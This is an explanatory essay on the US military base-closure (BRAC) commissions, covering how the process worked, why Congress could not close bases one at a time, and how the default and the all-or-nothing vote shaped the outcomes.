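# Base Realignment and Closure Commissions and All-or-Nothing Congressional Votes

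## How the base-closure process worked

The United States used the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) process to close or shrink hundreds of domestic military sites. BRAC rounds took place in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. In each round, an independent commission settled on one list of bases, and the Defense Department had to carry out the entire list unless Congress passed a law rejecting all of it. The commission could close a base or realign it, which means moving units or functions elsewhere while keeping the base open.

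The Defense Department shut many Second World War bases in the 1960s and 1970s, and Congress responded in 1977 with a law that required lengthy studies and reports before any large closure. No major base closed between 1977 and 1991, according to *Military Base Closures*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. The BRAC process ended this standstill. The first four commissions recommended 98 major closures and hundreds of smaller ones, and all four lists took effect. The 2005 round brought the total number of major closures to more than 100.

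Falling demand for bases explains part of the change, but the procedure itself must explain some of it too. The armed forces began to shrink late in the Reagan administration, and the end of the Cold War left them with far more property than they could use. But Congress passed the first BRAC law in October 1988, a year before the Berlin Wall fell, and several earlier attempts to loosen the 1977 restrictions had failed.

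Congress has two chambers: the House of Representatives, whose members each represent one district, and the Senate, where each state has two members. A proposal normally goes first to a committee, which may rewrite or ignore it, and then to the whole chamber (the "floor"), where members can offer amendments. A joint resolution works like an ordinary bill and becomes law if both chambers pass it and the President signs it. If the President refuses to sign it (a veto), Congress can still make it law by a two-thirds vote in each chamber (an override).

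### From the force plan to the commission's list

Every round after the first ran under the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990. The amended Act, the *Base Closure Statute*, sets a deadline for almost every step.

The Defense Secretary began with a force-structure plan, which set out the threats the country would probably face over the next six years, the funding it could expect, and the units it would need as a result. The plan could not refer, directly or indirectly, to any domestic base that might close, so the Defense Department had to commit to a force size before anyone argued about where to put the units.

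The Secretary then had to publish draft selection criteria in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of notices, and take public comments for at least 30 days. For the 1991 round, the draft appeared on November 30, 1990, and the final version on February 15, 1991. Congress could have rejected the criteria by joint resolution until March 15 but did not.

There were eight criteria. Four made up what the Department called military value:

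- what a base contributed to current and future missions and to readiness
- the availability and condition of its land, facilities and airspace
- its capacity to absorb more forces in an emergency
- its running costs and staffing

The fifth criterion was the return on investment, including the number of years before savings would exceed costs. The remaining three covered the local economy, the ability of surrounding communities to support the forces stationed there, and the environment. Savings ranked below military value, and the Congressional Research Service points out in a 2019 overview that no round had a savings target.

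Once the plan and criteria were fixed, the Secretary could publish a list of proposed closures and realignments. The deadlines were April 15, 1991, March 15, 1993 and March 1, 1995. Secretary Dick Cheney announced the 1991 list three days early. Within a week of sending a list, the Secretary had to justify including each base.

Several smaller rules governed how the Department chose bases. It had to consider all domestic bases equally, whether or not they had come up for closure before. It had to disregard any planning a town had done for losing its base, so towns were not penalized for preparing. Senior officials who supplied information had to certify that it was accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. The Department also had to open that information to Congress, the commission and Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability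 Office). The GAO then had to report on the list and how the Department had chosen it, by April 15 under the amended Act.

The President nominated the commission's eight members and the Senate confirmed them. The President was supposed to consult the leaders of both parties in Congress about six of the eight seats. The commission met only in 1991, 1993 and 1995, which were not congressional election years. If the President missed the nomination deadline in 1993 or 1995, that year's round was cancelled.

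The commissioners held public hearings on the Secretary's list, and witnesses testified under oath after November 1993. The commission could change an entry only if it found that the Secretary had "deviated substantially" from the force-structure plan and the criteria. To add a base or enlarge a realignment, it also had to find that the change fitted the plan and the criteria, publish a notice at least 45 days before it reported, and hold hearings on that specific change. It could take a base off the list without these extra steps.

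By July 1 the commission sent its own list to the President, explaining every change it had made to the Secretary's. The President then had until July 15 to approve or disapprove it. He could not remove individual bases, so if he objected to any part, he had to return the list with his reasons. The commission then had until August 15 to send him a revised one. If Congress had not received a fully approved list by September 1, the round ended with no closures. In the first four rounds no President sent a list back, although Bill Clinton accepted the 1995 list only after a public dispute.

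### Congress's 45 days

Once the President forwarded the list, Congress had 45 days to block it, or until the end of its annual session if that came sooner. Recesses of more than three days did not count toward the 45 days. Congress could block the list only through a joint resolution of disapproval covering all of it. If Congress did nothing, the closures went ahead by default.

Special rules governed the resolution. Procedures of this type, which set deadlines and bar amendments for one kind of measure, go by the name of fast-track procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) traces the sequence:

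1. Any member of either chamber could introduce a resolution within ten days of the President's sending the list.
2. The resolution went to that chamber's Armed Services Committee. If the committee had not reported one back by the twentieth day, the resolution went to the floor without it.
3. From the third day after that, any member who had given a day's notice could move to take it up. Opponents could not debate or postpone the motion, and supporters could repeat it if it failed.
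4. Debate lasted at most two hours, split equally between the sides. No one could offer an amendment.
5. The chamber voted, with a simple majority deciding.

The wording of a resolution to reject the recommendations was also fixed. The *United States Senate Manual* reproduces the one permitted sentence, in which "Congress disapproves the recommendations of the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission", followed by the date on which the President submitted them. The resolution could not name individual bases, so a member who wanted to save one had to ask colleagues to reject all the recommendations.

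Congress often uses fast-track rules to help a measure pass, but here they guaranteed opponents of the closure list a prompt vote on a resolution to reject it. No committee chairman could block the resolution, and no senator could filibuster it. Members from affected districts could not complain that party leaders had denied them a hearing, but they also could not bargain over the list, amend it or delay the vote.

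If both chambers passed a resolution rejecting the list, it went to the President, who had approved the list a few weeks before. He was likely to veto the resolution, and Congress would then have needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

These rules were less rigid than they look, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedure at any time. The House postponed its 1989 vote by unanimous consent. In 1993 the Senate cut its debate from two hours to one. In 2005 the House reserved the motion to take up the resolution for the Majority Leader or a member he chose, so ordinary members could no longer force the House to consider it. Neither chamber, however, ever used this power to alter the closure list or allow a vote on an individual base.

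### Closing the bases

When the 45 days ran out, the Secretary was legally required to close every base the commission had listed for closure and realign every base it had listed for realignment. He had to start within two years of the President's sending the list to Congress and finish within six. While the Act was in force, large domestic bases could be closed only through this process, except for reasons of national security or a military emergency. Outside this process, the Department could not even spend money to publicly identify a large base as a candidate for closure.

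Closing a base meant moving its functions out and disposing of the property, and the disposal often took much longer. The Secretary could give nearby communities planning grants and economic aid, and could transfer land to a local redevelopment authority, sometimes free of charge, to help create jobs. Environmental clean-up could take decades. The five rounds designated 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or realignment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). In 2023 the Department still had land to dispose of at 42 of them. On average, each round cut the Department's infrastructure by about 5%, measured by the cost of rebuilding it at current prices.

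### How the 1988 and 2005 rounds differed

The first round was simpler. Under the *Defense Authorization Amendments and Base Closure and Realignment Act* (1988), the Defense Secretary appointed all twelve commissioners, and the commission reviewed every base in the country and drew up the list itself instead of revising one from the Department. On December 29, 1988, it recommended closing or realigning 145 bases. The Secretary, not the President, then had to accept all of the recommendations by January 16, 1989, or none could go ahead. Congress's 45-day review period began on March 1. The Department could not begin any closure before January 1990, and it had to start them all by the end of September 1991 and finish by the end of September 1995. Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire was the first to close, in the spring of 1991.

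Congress generally regarded that round as a success, though some complained that the choice of bases was partisan. The process broke down in early 1990, when Cheney issued his own list without a commission because he thought closing bases was the executive branch's job. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, rejected the list because too many of the bases were in Democratic districts, and he argued that only another commission could produce a fair one. The 1990 Act combined the two approaches by having the Secretary propose a list that a commission could change.

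Congress kept that sequence for the 2005 round but tightened it. The force-structure plan now had to look ahead 20 years instead of six, and an inventory of American bases worldwide had to accompany it. The round could proceed only if the Secretary certified that more closures were necessary and that they would yield annual net savings for each military department by fiscal year 2011. Congress also wrote the criteria, which the Department had drafted in earlier rounds, into the statute and gave military value explicit priority.

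Adding a base to the Secretary's list also became harder. The commission grew to nine members, and seven had to agree to any addition. At least two had to visit the base, and the Secretary had 15 days to explain why he had left it off. The deadlines were all later: May 16 for the Secretary's list, July 1 for the auditors' review, September 8 for the commission's report, and November 7 for the President's final approval.

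GAO (2005) found that the Secretary's proposals outnumbered those of all earlier rounds combined. According to a U.S. House of Representatives committee report, the commission approved 119 of his 190 recommendations unchanged and 45 with amendments, significantly modified 13, rejected 13, and added five of its own. The round cost far more than planned.

### The rounds and the votes

Official tallies of closures differ slightly, partly because agencies define a "major" base differently and some count partial closures. GAO (1995) counted 70 major bases fully or partly closed in the first three rounds. For 2005, the Secretary defined a major base as one that would cost more than $100 million to replace. The total of 98 for the first four rounds comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), as do all the data in the table. The closures listed are examples that CRS classes as major in its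 base-by-base list, and the votes come from its record of disapproval resolutions. A vote "for" is a vote to reject the whole closure list.

| Round | Examples of major closures | Vote on disapproval | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Presidio of San Francisco; Fort Sheridan, Illinois | House, April 18, 1989 | 43 | 381 |
| 1991 | Fort Ord, California; Loring, Maine | House, July 30, 1991 | 60 | 364 |
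| 1993 | Mare Island Naval Shipyard, California; Glenview Naval Air Station, Illinois | Senate, September 20, 1993 | 12 | 83 |
| 1995 | Fort McClellan, Alabama; South Weymouth Naval Air Station, Massachusetts | House, September 8, 1995 | 75 | 343 |
| 2005 | Walter Reed Army Medical Center, Washington, D.C.; Fort McPherson, Georgia | House, October 27, 2005 | 85 | 324 |

Members introduced ten disapproval resolutions over the five rounds. Five came to a vote and all five failed, so no President ever had to decide whether to veto one. Whenever an Armed Services Committee reported a resolution, it recommended against passage. John McCain's 1989 resolution never left committee. Arlen Specter introduced one in the Senate in July 1991, and the Senate postponed it indefinitely the following February, months after the House had settled the matter.

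About one in ten House members who voted on the 1988 list voted to reject it, and the share rose at each later House vote, reaching about one in five in 2005. Some of the increase may reflect the lists themselves, which differed a great deal from round to round. Even in 2005, the votes to reject were well under half the number needed for a simple majority, let alone to override a veto.

The authority for the process expired in April 2006. The Defense Department asked for another round in every budget request from fiscal year 2013 to fiscal year 2018, and Congress declined each time. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department had not asked again as of May 2025.

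## Why Congress could not close bases by ordinary votes

In the 1960s the Defense Department closed bases without asking Congress. Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, announced 73 closures in 1961, 33 in 1963 and 158 in 1964. Members of Congress from the affected districts complained at hearings, but the Department went ahead. According to a count cited by the economist Charlotte Twight in *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* (1989), the Department announced 954 closures and realignments between 1960 and 1969 and carried out all but two.

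Congress began to push back after McNamara announced 95 closures in November 1964, two weeks after the presidential election. The next year it passed a bill that would have delayed closures by 120 days and allowed new proposals only between January and April. Johnson vetoed it, and Congress settled for a 30-day wait for bases with more than 250 staff. The weaker law changed little. Only 16 of the 127 bases in the Department's December 1965 announcement were large enough to fall under it, and the Department later announced 280 closures and realignments in October 1969 and 341 in March 1970.

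### The 1977 law and the spending riders

In March 1976, as the military shrank after the Vietnam War, the Air Force proposed cutting Loring Air Force Base in northern Maine by 83%. Senator Edmund Muskie and the rest of the Maine delegation became leading supporters of a law to slow base closures. President Ford vetoed the first version in July. The House voted 270 to 131 to override him, but the Senate's vote of 51 to 42 fell short of two-thirds, according to a White House memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Ford signed a second version in September, and Congress made it permanent in 1977.

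The law, section 2687 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, set out four steps for closing a large base:

1. The Department announced that the base was a candidate for closure.
2. It studied the effects under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to examine environmental consequences before deciding on a major action.
3. It sent Congress its decision with a detailed justification, including the strategic, budgetary and local economic consequences.
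4. It waited 60 days.

The vetoed bill had set a much longer wait, but the change made little difference because the environmental studies took about a year anyway.

None of these steps gave Congress a vote. *Base Realignments and Closures* (1988), the first commission's report, overstates the law by saying it required congressional approval for larger closures. Lawrence Korb, the assistant defense secretary who dealt with bases in the early 1980s, described the law more accurately when he called it "the functional equivalent of giving Congress a veto".

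Opponents could block base closures by delaying them. George Schlossberg estimates in *How Congress Cleared the Bases* that the environmental process took 10 to 18 months if nobody sued, and somebody almost always did. Local lawsuits held up the closure of Rickenbacker Air Force Base in Ohio for six years. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Baits Congress on Closing Military Bases* (1986), a congressional aide said that opponents could keep a case going until a new administration took office.

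Delay also gave members time to attach provisions called spending riders to funding bills. A rider usually named one base and barred the Department from spending money to close it. It lasted only as long as the funding did, so Congress renewed it every year. According to Schlossberg, the executive branch believed that no spending restriction could stop the President, as commander in chief, from moving troops. The Department never tested this belief, because Congress could have retaliated by using its clear power to restrict weapons or troop numbers.

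Some of the bases that survived had almost no military use left. The Army founded Fort Douglas in Salt Lake City in 1862 to guard telegraph and stagecoach routes and to keep watch on the Mormon settlers. By the 1980s it had shrunk to 1% of its original size, and much of what remained lay in the middle of the University of Utah campus. Utah's members of Congress blocked the Carter administration's attempt to close it, and it stayed open until the 1988 round.

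The Naval Academy's dairy farm in Maryland lasted even longer. The Navy set it up in 1911 after contaminated milk caused a typhoid outbreak among its students. By the 1960s commercial dairies could supply safe milk for less, and in 1965 the Navy decided to close the farm, which would have saved $83,803 a year. Congress passed a law in 1967 forbidding the closure. Charles Mathias, a Maryland representative, opposed the law and hoped another federal agency would bring more jobs to the land. Congress did not lift the ban until 1998.

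The Department proposed 85 closures and realignments in 1978 and 157 in 1979, then sent Congress no new lists until 1985. That year Korb testified that over the previous decade the Department had studied 24 of its 601 major bases in the continental United States as leading candidates for closure, and had closed eight. He said action by Congress, or the threat of it, had kept most of the others open.

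In 1985 Congress dropped the requirement to name a base as a candidate first, but it also required the Department to submit closures with its annual budget request, which left about ten days a year to do so. Each service then put forward one base. The Army withdrew its candidate, a laboratory in Watertown, Massachusetts. The Air Force chose Mather Air Force Base near Sacramento, and Congress promptly barred the service from spending money even to study the closure.

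Scholars and participants have explained this deadlock in three main ways: the local losses from a closure outweighed savings spread across the country, members protected one another's bases, and Congress did not trust the Pentagon.

### Local losses and national savings

The political scientist Kenneth Mayer describes base closure as a "collective dilemma" in a 1999 article for the Cato Institute. Each member of Congress does what makes sense for his own district, and together they produce a result that none of them wants. The largest bases employ tens of thousands of people, whose jobs matter a great deal to the local member, while the savings from closing one are worth very little to any single taxpayer.

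Members may have overestimated the losses. A Pentagon survey of former bases counted 138,138 new civilian jobs on sites that had lost 93,424 between 1961 and 1986, and Mayer cites later independent studies that also found milder effects than towns had feared. But recovery could take years, and House members face election every two years.

This account explains why Maine's delegation fought for Loring, but not why it won. Closing Loring would have hurt the constituents of one or two of the 435 House members, while everyone else's constituents stood to gain a little. If local losses had been the only factor, a majority could have outvoted each affected member in turn. McNamara's closures went ahead even though they also eliminated jobs in the affected towns.

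Comparing domestic bases with overseas ones does little to show which explanation is right. In September 1990 Cheney announced that the United States would shut 94 facilities in West Germany, which he could do without approval from Congress (Los Angeles Times 1990). His list of domestic closures from the same year failed. This fits the idea that local jobs were the obstacle, since no member of Congress represents a German town. It fits the other two explanations equally well, because with an overseas base members have no colleague to protect and the Pentagon has no member to punish.

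### Protecting each other's bases

Conversable Economist's *Update on the Military Base Realignment and Closure Process* (2025) attributes the deadlock over base closures to members' fear that if they voted to cut bases elsewhere, their own could be next. Mayer describes a more deliberate form of vote trading, in which a member opposes cuts to other members' programs to earn support for his own.

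The 1979 list is the best evidence for this explanation. Robert Pirie, an assistant defense secretary at the time, later said that announcing so many closures together had been a terrible mistake because it "consolidated the opposition". The congressional aide who described the waiting tactic also said that members threatened to gang up on other administration proposals until the Department dropped its plans, and that large delegations such as California's were good at this. The vote to override Ford also supports the explanation. The 270 representatives who voted for a general measure to slow closures far outnumbered the 147 bases on that year's list, so many of them were probably guarding against future closures in their own districts.

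There is less evidence that members made explicit deals with each other. Korb described bargains between individual members and the Pentagon. He testified that on at least ten occasions, a member had telephoned to say that if the Department wanted his vote on another matter, it should leave a base alone. Such a member did not need a majority to agree with him about the base if the Pentagon needed his vote on something else.

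Riders similarly helped members protect bases. Twight notes that Congress could put them into annual military construction bills so large that a President would hardly dare veto them. A President who disliked the rider on Mather, a base in Sacramento, could remove it only by rejecting the whole bill, and few members had a reason to reopen the bill over one base. So Congress could keep protecting unneeded bases one at a time even if a majority favored closing them in general.

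The coalition protecting bases was also less solid than the record of closures suggests. A 1987 proposal to let a commission choose which bases to close lost in the House by only 199 votes to 192, according to the Associated Press' *Budget Cuts May Force Closure of Some Bases*. Nearly half of those voting were willing to give up the power to save their own bases, provided someone other than the Pentagon made the choice.

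### Why Congress distrusted the Pentagon

Members had long suspected the Pentagon of using closures to reward friends and punish critics. Sam Rayburn, Speaker of the House for most of the 1940s and 1950s, reportedly advised new members not to seek bases, because the Pentagon could take away a payroll as arbitrarily as it had granted one. In a 1985 debate, Senator Carl Levin said that the executive branch had used closures "as a club over Members of Congress", and that the 1977 law existed to prevent this.

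The Department had also misled and stonewalled members. In January 1961 an Army general wrote to Representative Peter Frelinghuysen that there were no plans to discontinue the Raritan Arsenal. The Army had finished a survey of the arsenal the previous July, and in February it decided to close the arsenal. When Representative Margaret Heckler asked for the studies behind the 1973 closures in New England, the Navy refused to hand them over, and the Air Force replied that it had partly destroyed its own. The Air Force cited efficiency when it moved its communications service from Scott Air Force Base in Illinois to Richards-Gebaur in Missouri in 1970, and again four years later when it decided to move the service back.

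The savings estimates were unreliable too. In 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told a House panel that a move costing $240 million and saving $40 million a year would pay for itself in six years, though he also said that savings normally began only in the fifth year. Twight recalculated the example with a 10% discount rate, which treats money saved later as worth less than money spent now. Six years of savings, starting after year five, were worth about $109 million, less than half the cost. On these assumptions the move would take 48 years to pay for itself, or just under 20 if the Defense Department spread the cost over the first five years.

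An offer by Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger in February 1986 strengthened the suspicion of partisanship. Under pressure to find budget cuts, he offered to close three bases in the districts of House Speaker Tip O'Neill, Budget Committee chairman William Gray and Patricia Schroeder of the Armed Services Committee, all Democrats who criticized Pentagon spending. Closing the bases would have saved $68 million a year, $58 million of it at Lowry Air Force Base outside Denver. A Pentagon spokesman denied any political motive and said the offer was a way to find out whether Congress was serious about closing bases, which still implied that Weinberger had chosen these three to make a point.

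The other episode was Cheney's list of January 1990. Aspin complained that 21 of its 32 domestic bases were in Democratic districts, Stars and Stripes (1990) reported. Cheney replied that there were more Democrats in Congress and that they represented a large share of the bases. Aspin's count gives that reply some support, because Democrats held roughly three in five House seats, so an even spread would have put about 19 of the 32 bases in their districts. The job losses are harder to explain this way, since Democrats charged that 98% of them fell in their districts, but that figure comes from the people making the accusation.

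The Department could not show that Cheney's list of bases was nonpartisan, because it had kept too few records. GAO's *Military Bases* (1991) found that Cheney's office had given the services no written guidance or criteria. The Navy had picked its bases from suggestions by officials under the Navy Secretary. The Air Force command that chose Eaker Air Force Base in Arkansas had scored it against five others but had thrown away most of the supporting documents, so the auditors could not tell whether the choice was reasonable. Nothing in the report shows that the list was partisan.

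Distrust alone cannot account for the deadlock, because members also defended jobs when an independent review supported the Pentagon. The GAO checked the Pentagon's case at Loring and at Fort Dix in New Jersey and largely supported it. At Fort Dix, the GAO estimated annual savings of $15.8 million for a one-time cost of $72.5 million. Members from both states kept fighting the Pentagon's plans. Maine's delegation got Congress to spend so much on new buildings at Loring, against the Department's wishes, that by 1985 Korb said closing it no longer made sense.

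Yet distrust did decide one vote. Along with his 1990 list, Cheney proposed a law that copied the 1988 procedure but left out the commission, so the Pentagon would choose the bases itself. Schlossberg records that the Senate passed it and the House soundly defeated it. Within months, Congress had approved new rounds under an independent commission. The comparison with 1988 is imperfect because members voting on Cheney's proposal already knew which bases he wanted to close, while members voting in 1988 did not know which bases would be chosen. But the House gave control of closures to a commission in both 1988 and 1990 and refused to give it to Cheney.

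### Twight's case against the statutes

Twight asks why members of Congress, who had always wanted to save their bases, succeeded only after 1976. She argues that the law itself produced much of the parochialism that people blamed on Congress. Before 1976 a member could protest a closure and lose, and his voters had little reason to hold the loss against him. The new law gave him hearings, studies, lawsuits and deadlines he could use to stop a closure, so failing to use them looked like neglect. Korb told a House committee that the system "basically compels" a member to use the law to block what his voters want blocked.

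On this view, the solution was to let members keep resisting closures but limit what their resistance could achieve. At a 1985 hearing, Senator Phil Gramm of Texas described the result he wanted. He would plead for his base, lie down in front of the bulldozers and have an aide drag him clear at the last second. The base would close, but voters would remember that he had fought to the end.

The numbers before and after 1976 support Twight, but they exaggerate the contrast. The 954 actions of the 1960s include only those the Pentagon chose to announce, and it may have avoided bases with powerful defenders. Twight cites a study by the political scientist Douglas Arnold of Army and Air Force decisions between 1952 and 1974, which found that bases without a representative on the military committees were more than twice as likely to close as the others. Members of Congress also protected the dairy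 farm in 1967 and the Camp Pendleton Marine base in California in 1971, before the new law existed.

The statute made it easy to defend a base, but Maine's members had helped create it because they wanted to defend one. Twight accepts this and concludes that local interests are likely to shape any rules Congress writes for itself. Her argument is strongest in explaining why the deadlock lasted, because repealing the law meant asking members to give up the best protection their bases had ever had.

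### Armey's proposal

Dick Armey, a Texas Republican in his second term in the House, introduced a bill in early 1987 to let an independent commission choose which bases to close. The Grace Commission, a presidential panel on government waste, had recommended something similar in 1983. Armey's proposal lost by seven votes in 1987.

Each explanation of the deadlock called for a different remedy. If local losses were the problem, closures had to proceed over the affected members' objections, and those members needed someone else to blame. Armey's plan allowed the Defense Secretary to close the listed bases unless Congress acted to stop him. If members were protecting each other's bases, they had to consider the whole list at once, with no chance to remove individual bases. Funding for closures also had to be separate from the list of bases. In 1985, Gramm had proposed a general closure fund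 of $1 billion a year, but Congress stripped it out.

Distrust of the Pentagon led to limits on its power. A commission would choose the bases, and the Secretary would have to accept the whole list or none of it, so that he could not spare his friends' bases. Mayer credits Armey with the further idea of having congressional leaders help select the commissioners. Congress adopted it only in 1990. Twight's argument implied that the old procedures also had to be removed. The 1988 Act allowed the Secretary to close listed bases without following section 2687 or existing spending restrictions.

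Carlucci helped by setting up the commission in May 1988, before the law passed, so that members could see who would make the choices. The timing also helped because the outgoing Reagan administration could take the blame. Even so, four House committees rewrote the bill so that it protected the bases it was meant to close, and Armey restored the original language on the House floor in July. Congress then dropped the committees' worst additions, including a requirement that it vote to approve the list. The final bill passed the House by 370 votes to 31 and the Senate by 82 to 7.

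Twight thought those margins were suspiciously large. The Act still required environmental studies before closures could begin, though not for choosing the bases, and it left Congress to fund closures through the annual budget. She expected members to use that power to save particular bases, as they had before, and suggested that many had voted for the reform because its loopholes made it easy to support. Congress did not use its funding power to block the closures. The first list went ahead, and Mayer reports that Congress appropriated the money for later rounds in advance.

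## The default and the all-or-nothing vote

Armey's plan combined a default with an all-or-nothing vote. The listed bases closed if Congress did nothing, and members could reject the whole list but could not change it. Every round used both devices, so the rounds alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed. Comparing them with congressional procedures that use only one device, or neither, helps to separate the effects.

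### Four procedures compared

Members can amend an ordinary bill, and if either chamber fails to pass it, nothing changes. A bill to close thirty bases would have needed a majority in both chambers and the President's signature. At every stage, a member with a base on the list could have proposed removing it, and colleagues with bases of their own would have had good reason to agree.

Trade agreements under fast track use the all-or-nothing vote without the default. Congress created this procedure in the Trade Act of 1974, because foreign governments were unlikely to make their best offers if Congress could rewrite the deal afterwards. The President negotiates an agreement and sends Congress a bill to put it into effect. Both chambers are supposed to vote within about 90 working days, and neither can amend the bill. The agreement takes effect only if both approve it. The House passed the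 North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, by 234 votes to 200.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 uses the default but not the all-or-nothing vote. Federal agencies send their new regulations to Congress, and each one takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, so members can reject one regulation and leave the rest alone. Until 2017 Congress had overturned only one, a rule on workplace injuries that it rejected in 2001. In 2017 and 2018 it overturned 16, mostly because of who was President. A President normally vetoes a resolution against his own administration's regulations, but a new President will readily sign one against his predecessor's.

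| Procedure | What Congress votes on | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | One measure, open to amendment | Nothing changes |
| Trade agreement under fast track | The whole agreement, with no amendments | The agreement does not take effect |
| Congressional Review Act | One regulation at a time | The regulation takes effect |
| BRAC | The whole list, with no amendments | The bases close |

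Base closures had already gone through a version of the third procedure. Under the 1977 law, the Defense Department could close a base after its studies and a 60-day wait, unless Congress passed legislation to stop it. Closure was therefore the legal default long before 1988, but this did not close many bases while members could still defend each one separately. Congress blocked closures one at a time with spending riders, and lawsuits delayed many of the others.

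Under the trade procedure, a package does not take effect by default, so Congress can block it by not voting. In April 2008 President George W. Bush sent Congress a bill to carry out a trade agreement with Colombia. Within days the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable, which stalled the agreement without rejecting it. Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011. Suspending the timetable for a BRAC resolution has the opposite effect, because the closures go ahead if Congress never votes.

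Congress has approved most of the trade agreements that Presidents have submitted under fast track, so an all-or-nothing vote can succeed even when the proposal does not take effect by default. But exporters lobby for trade agreements because they expect to profit, while no industry lobbies to close an Army post in someone else's state.

### What members compare a proposal with

Whether members accept a package depends on what they expect to get if they turn it down. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, explained how this gives power to whoever writes the proposal. They studied local votes on public spending, such as school budgets, in which an official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget and voters can only accept or refuse it. If they refuse, spending goes to a level the law has already fixed, which economists call the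 reversion point.

Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If a failed vote leaves the budget at $8 million, he will accept anything up to $12 million, because both amounts are $2 million from his ideal. If a failed vote leaves the schools with nothing, he will accept up to $20 million. An official who wants the largest possible budget will ask for the most this voter will accept. If a failed vote leaves the budget at $10 million or more, the official cannot get a majority for any increase.

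The worse the outcome if a proposal fails, the more whoever sets it can extract. Romer and Rosenthal therefore concluded that requiring voters to approve every dollar can lead to higher spending than letting officials raise some taxes on their own. They made the same point about 1970s proposals to start each federal program's budget from zero. Congress would not let important programs shut down, so agencies could use the threat of a zero budget to win more money.

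Oregon later provided a test of the theory. Before 1987, many of its school districts faced a very low or zero reversion point when voters turned down a budget. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least as many dollars as they had spent the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. Two of the three researchers had devised the theory, but because the state changed the rule, this is better evidence than a comparison between districts that had always differed.

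Romer and Rosenthal's theory has limits when applied to Congress because it assumes a single vote and leaves out vote trading, which is important in explaining base closures. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models an agenda setter who can keep making new proposals, each adapted to the result of the last vote. Under fairly general conditions, she ends up with her favorite outcome, whatever the starting point. A BRAC commission did not have that power because it could revise its list only once, if the President objected, and then it disbanded.

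With a school budget, a failed vote and no vote have the same result. Under BRAC, the listed bases closed if Congress did nothing, but every base stayed open if Congress rejected the list. The reversion point in a BRAC vote was therefore quite comfortable for members of Congress, who had lived with all the bases open for a decade. The commission could not use the threat of a failed vote to win support for closures, as an Oregon school board could to win parents' support for a budget.

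Members could still worry about what would follow a rejection. Joel Hefley, a Colorado Republican who had tried every year to postpone the 2005 round, voted to let the list stand. He told colleagues that rejecting it would guarantee another round very soon and put bases that had just escaped at risk again (Congressional Record, 2005). He was describing a worse reversion point than the legal one. His argument could persuade only members who believed that another round would follow, and Congress has not authorized one since 2005.

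### How the veto protected the list

The default mattered mainly because it raised the number of votes needed to block a list. If BRAC lists had needed congressional approval, opponents could have blocked one with a simple majority in either chamber. Because the lists took effect unless Congress enacted a joint resolution rejecting them, opponents needed a majority in both chambers and, if the President vetoed the resolution, two-thirds of both.

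If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. A President who supported the list could therefore protect it with the votes of either 146 representatives or 34 senators. In theory, a list that most members of both chambers opposed could take effect if the President and just over a third of one chamber preferred it to keeping every base open.

The deadline made an override even harder. Under the text of the Act in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Defense Base Closure and Realignment*, a resolution counted only if it became law within the 45-day period, which had to cover the committee stage, the votes in both chambers, the President's decision and any override. The Constitution gives a President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. In 2005 the House voted 42 days after Bush sent the list. Because recess days did not count,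 the period ran until November 9, but that left only 13 days for the remaining steps.

No round tested this protection. Even in 2005, opponents of the list lost by 324 votes to 85, which suggests that Congress might have approved the lists even if the law had required its approval.

The votes are an imperfect measure of support, though, because members knew the list would survive. Randy Forbes, a Virginia Republican, voted to reject the 2005 list even though his district stood to gain almost 7,000 military positions. In the House Committee on Armed Services' *Disapproving the Recommendations of the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission* (2005), he explained that he was protesting the process and would have voted the other way if his vote could have stopped the closures. Some of the 85 votes to reject the list therefore reflected weaker opposition than they appeared to.

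Some of the 324 votes to keep the list also reflected only weak support. Ike Skelton of Missouri, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, thought that neither the Department nor the commission had met the expected standard. He voted to keep the list partly because Congress had created the law and was, he said, obliged to follow it. It is easier for members to let a process continue than to vote to close a colleague's base, so a vote to approve the list would probably have been closer, though nobody can say by how much.

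### An invented example

A small example shows what each device does. The numbers are invented, and they measure political credit and blame, not money.

In a hypothetical legislature, ten members each have one base in their district. Closing a base brings the local member 6 units of blame and gives all ten members 0.4 units of credit for saving public money. The local member ends up with a net loss of 5.6, and each of the other nine gains 0.4.

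If the members vote on one base at a time and each considers only that vote, every closure passes by 9 to 1. After ten votes, every base is closed, and each member has received ten lots of credit, worth 4 in total, and one loss of 6, for a net of minus 2. They would all have done better to protect every base and stay at zero. Conversable Economist attributes the deadlock to fear of this outcome.

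A pact to protect all ten bases is worth keeping. A member who breaks it alone gains nothing, since the other nine still vote against the closure. The main danger is that six members might agree to save their own bases and close the other four. Each of the six would gain 1.6, and each of the four would lose 4.4. A member who does not know which group he would be in has a 60% chance of being among the six. That gives him an expected loss of 0.8, so he would prefer the pact.

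Now suppose that a commission will choose the bases, and that voters blame their member less because he did not make the choice. A member's loss when his base closes falls from 6 to 3. The commission will name three bases, and each of the ten is equally likely to be on the list. Each member expects credit for three closures, worth 1.2 in total, and has a 30% chance of losing 3, which is an expected loss of 0.9. Before the list is known, the plan is worth 0.3 to each member, so all ten vote for it.

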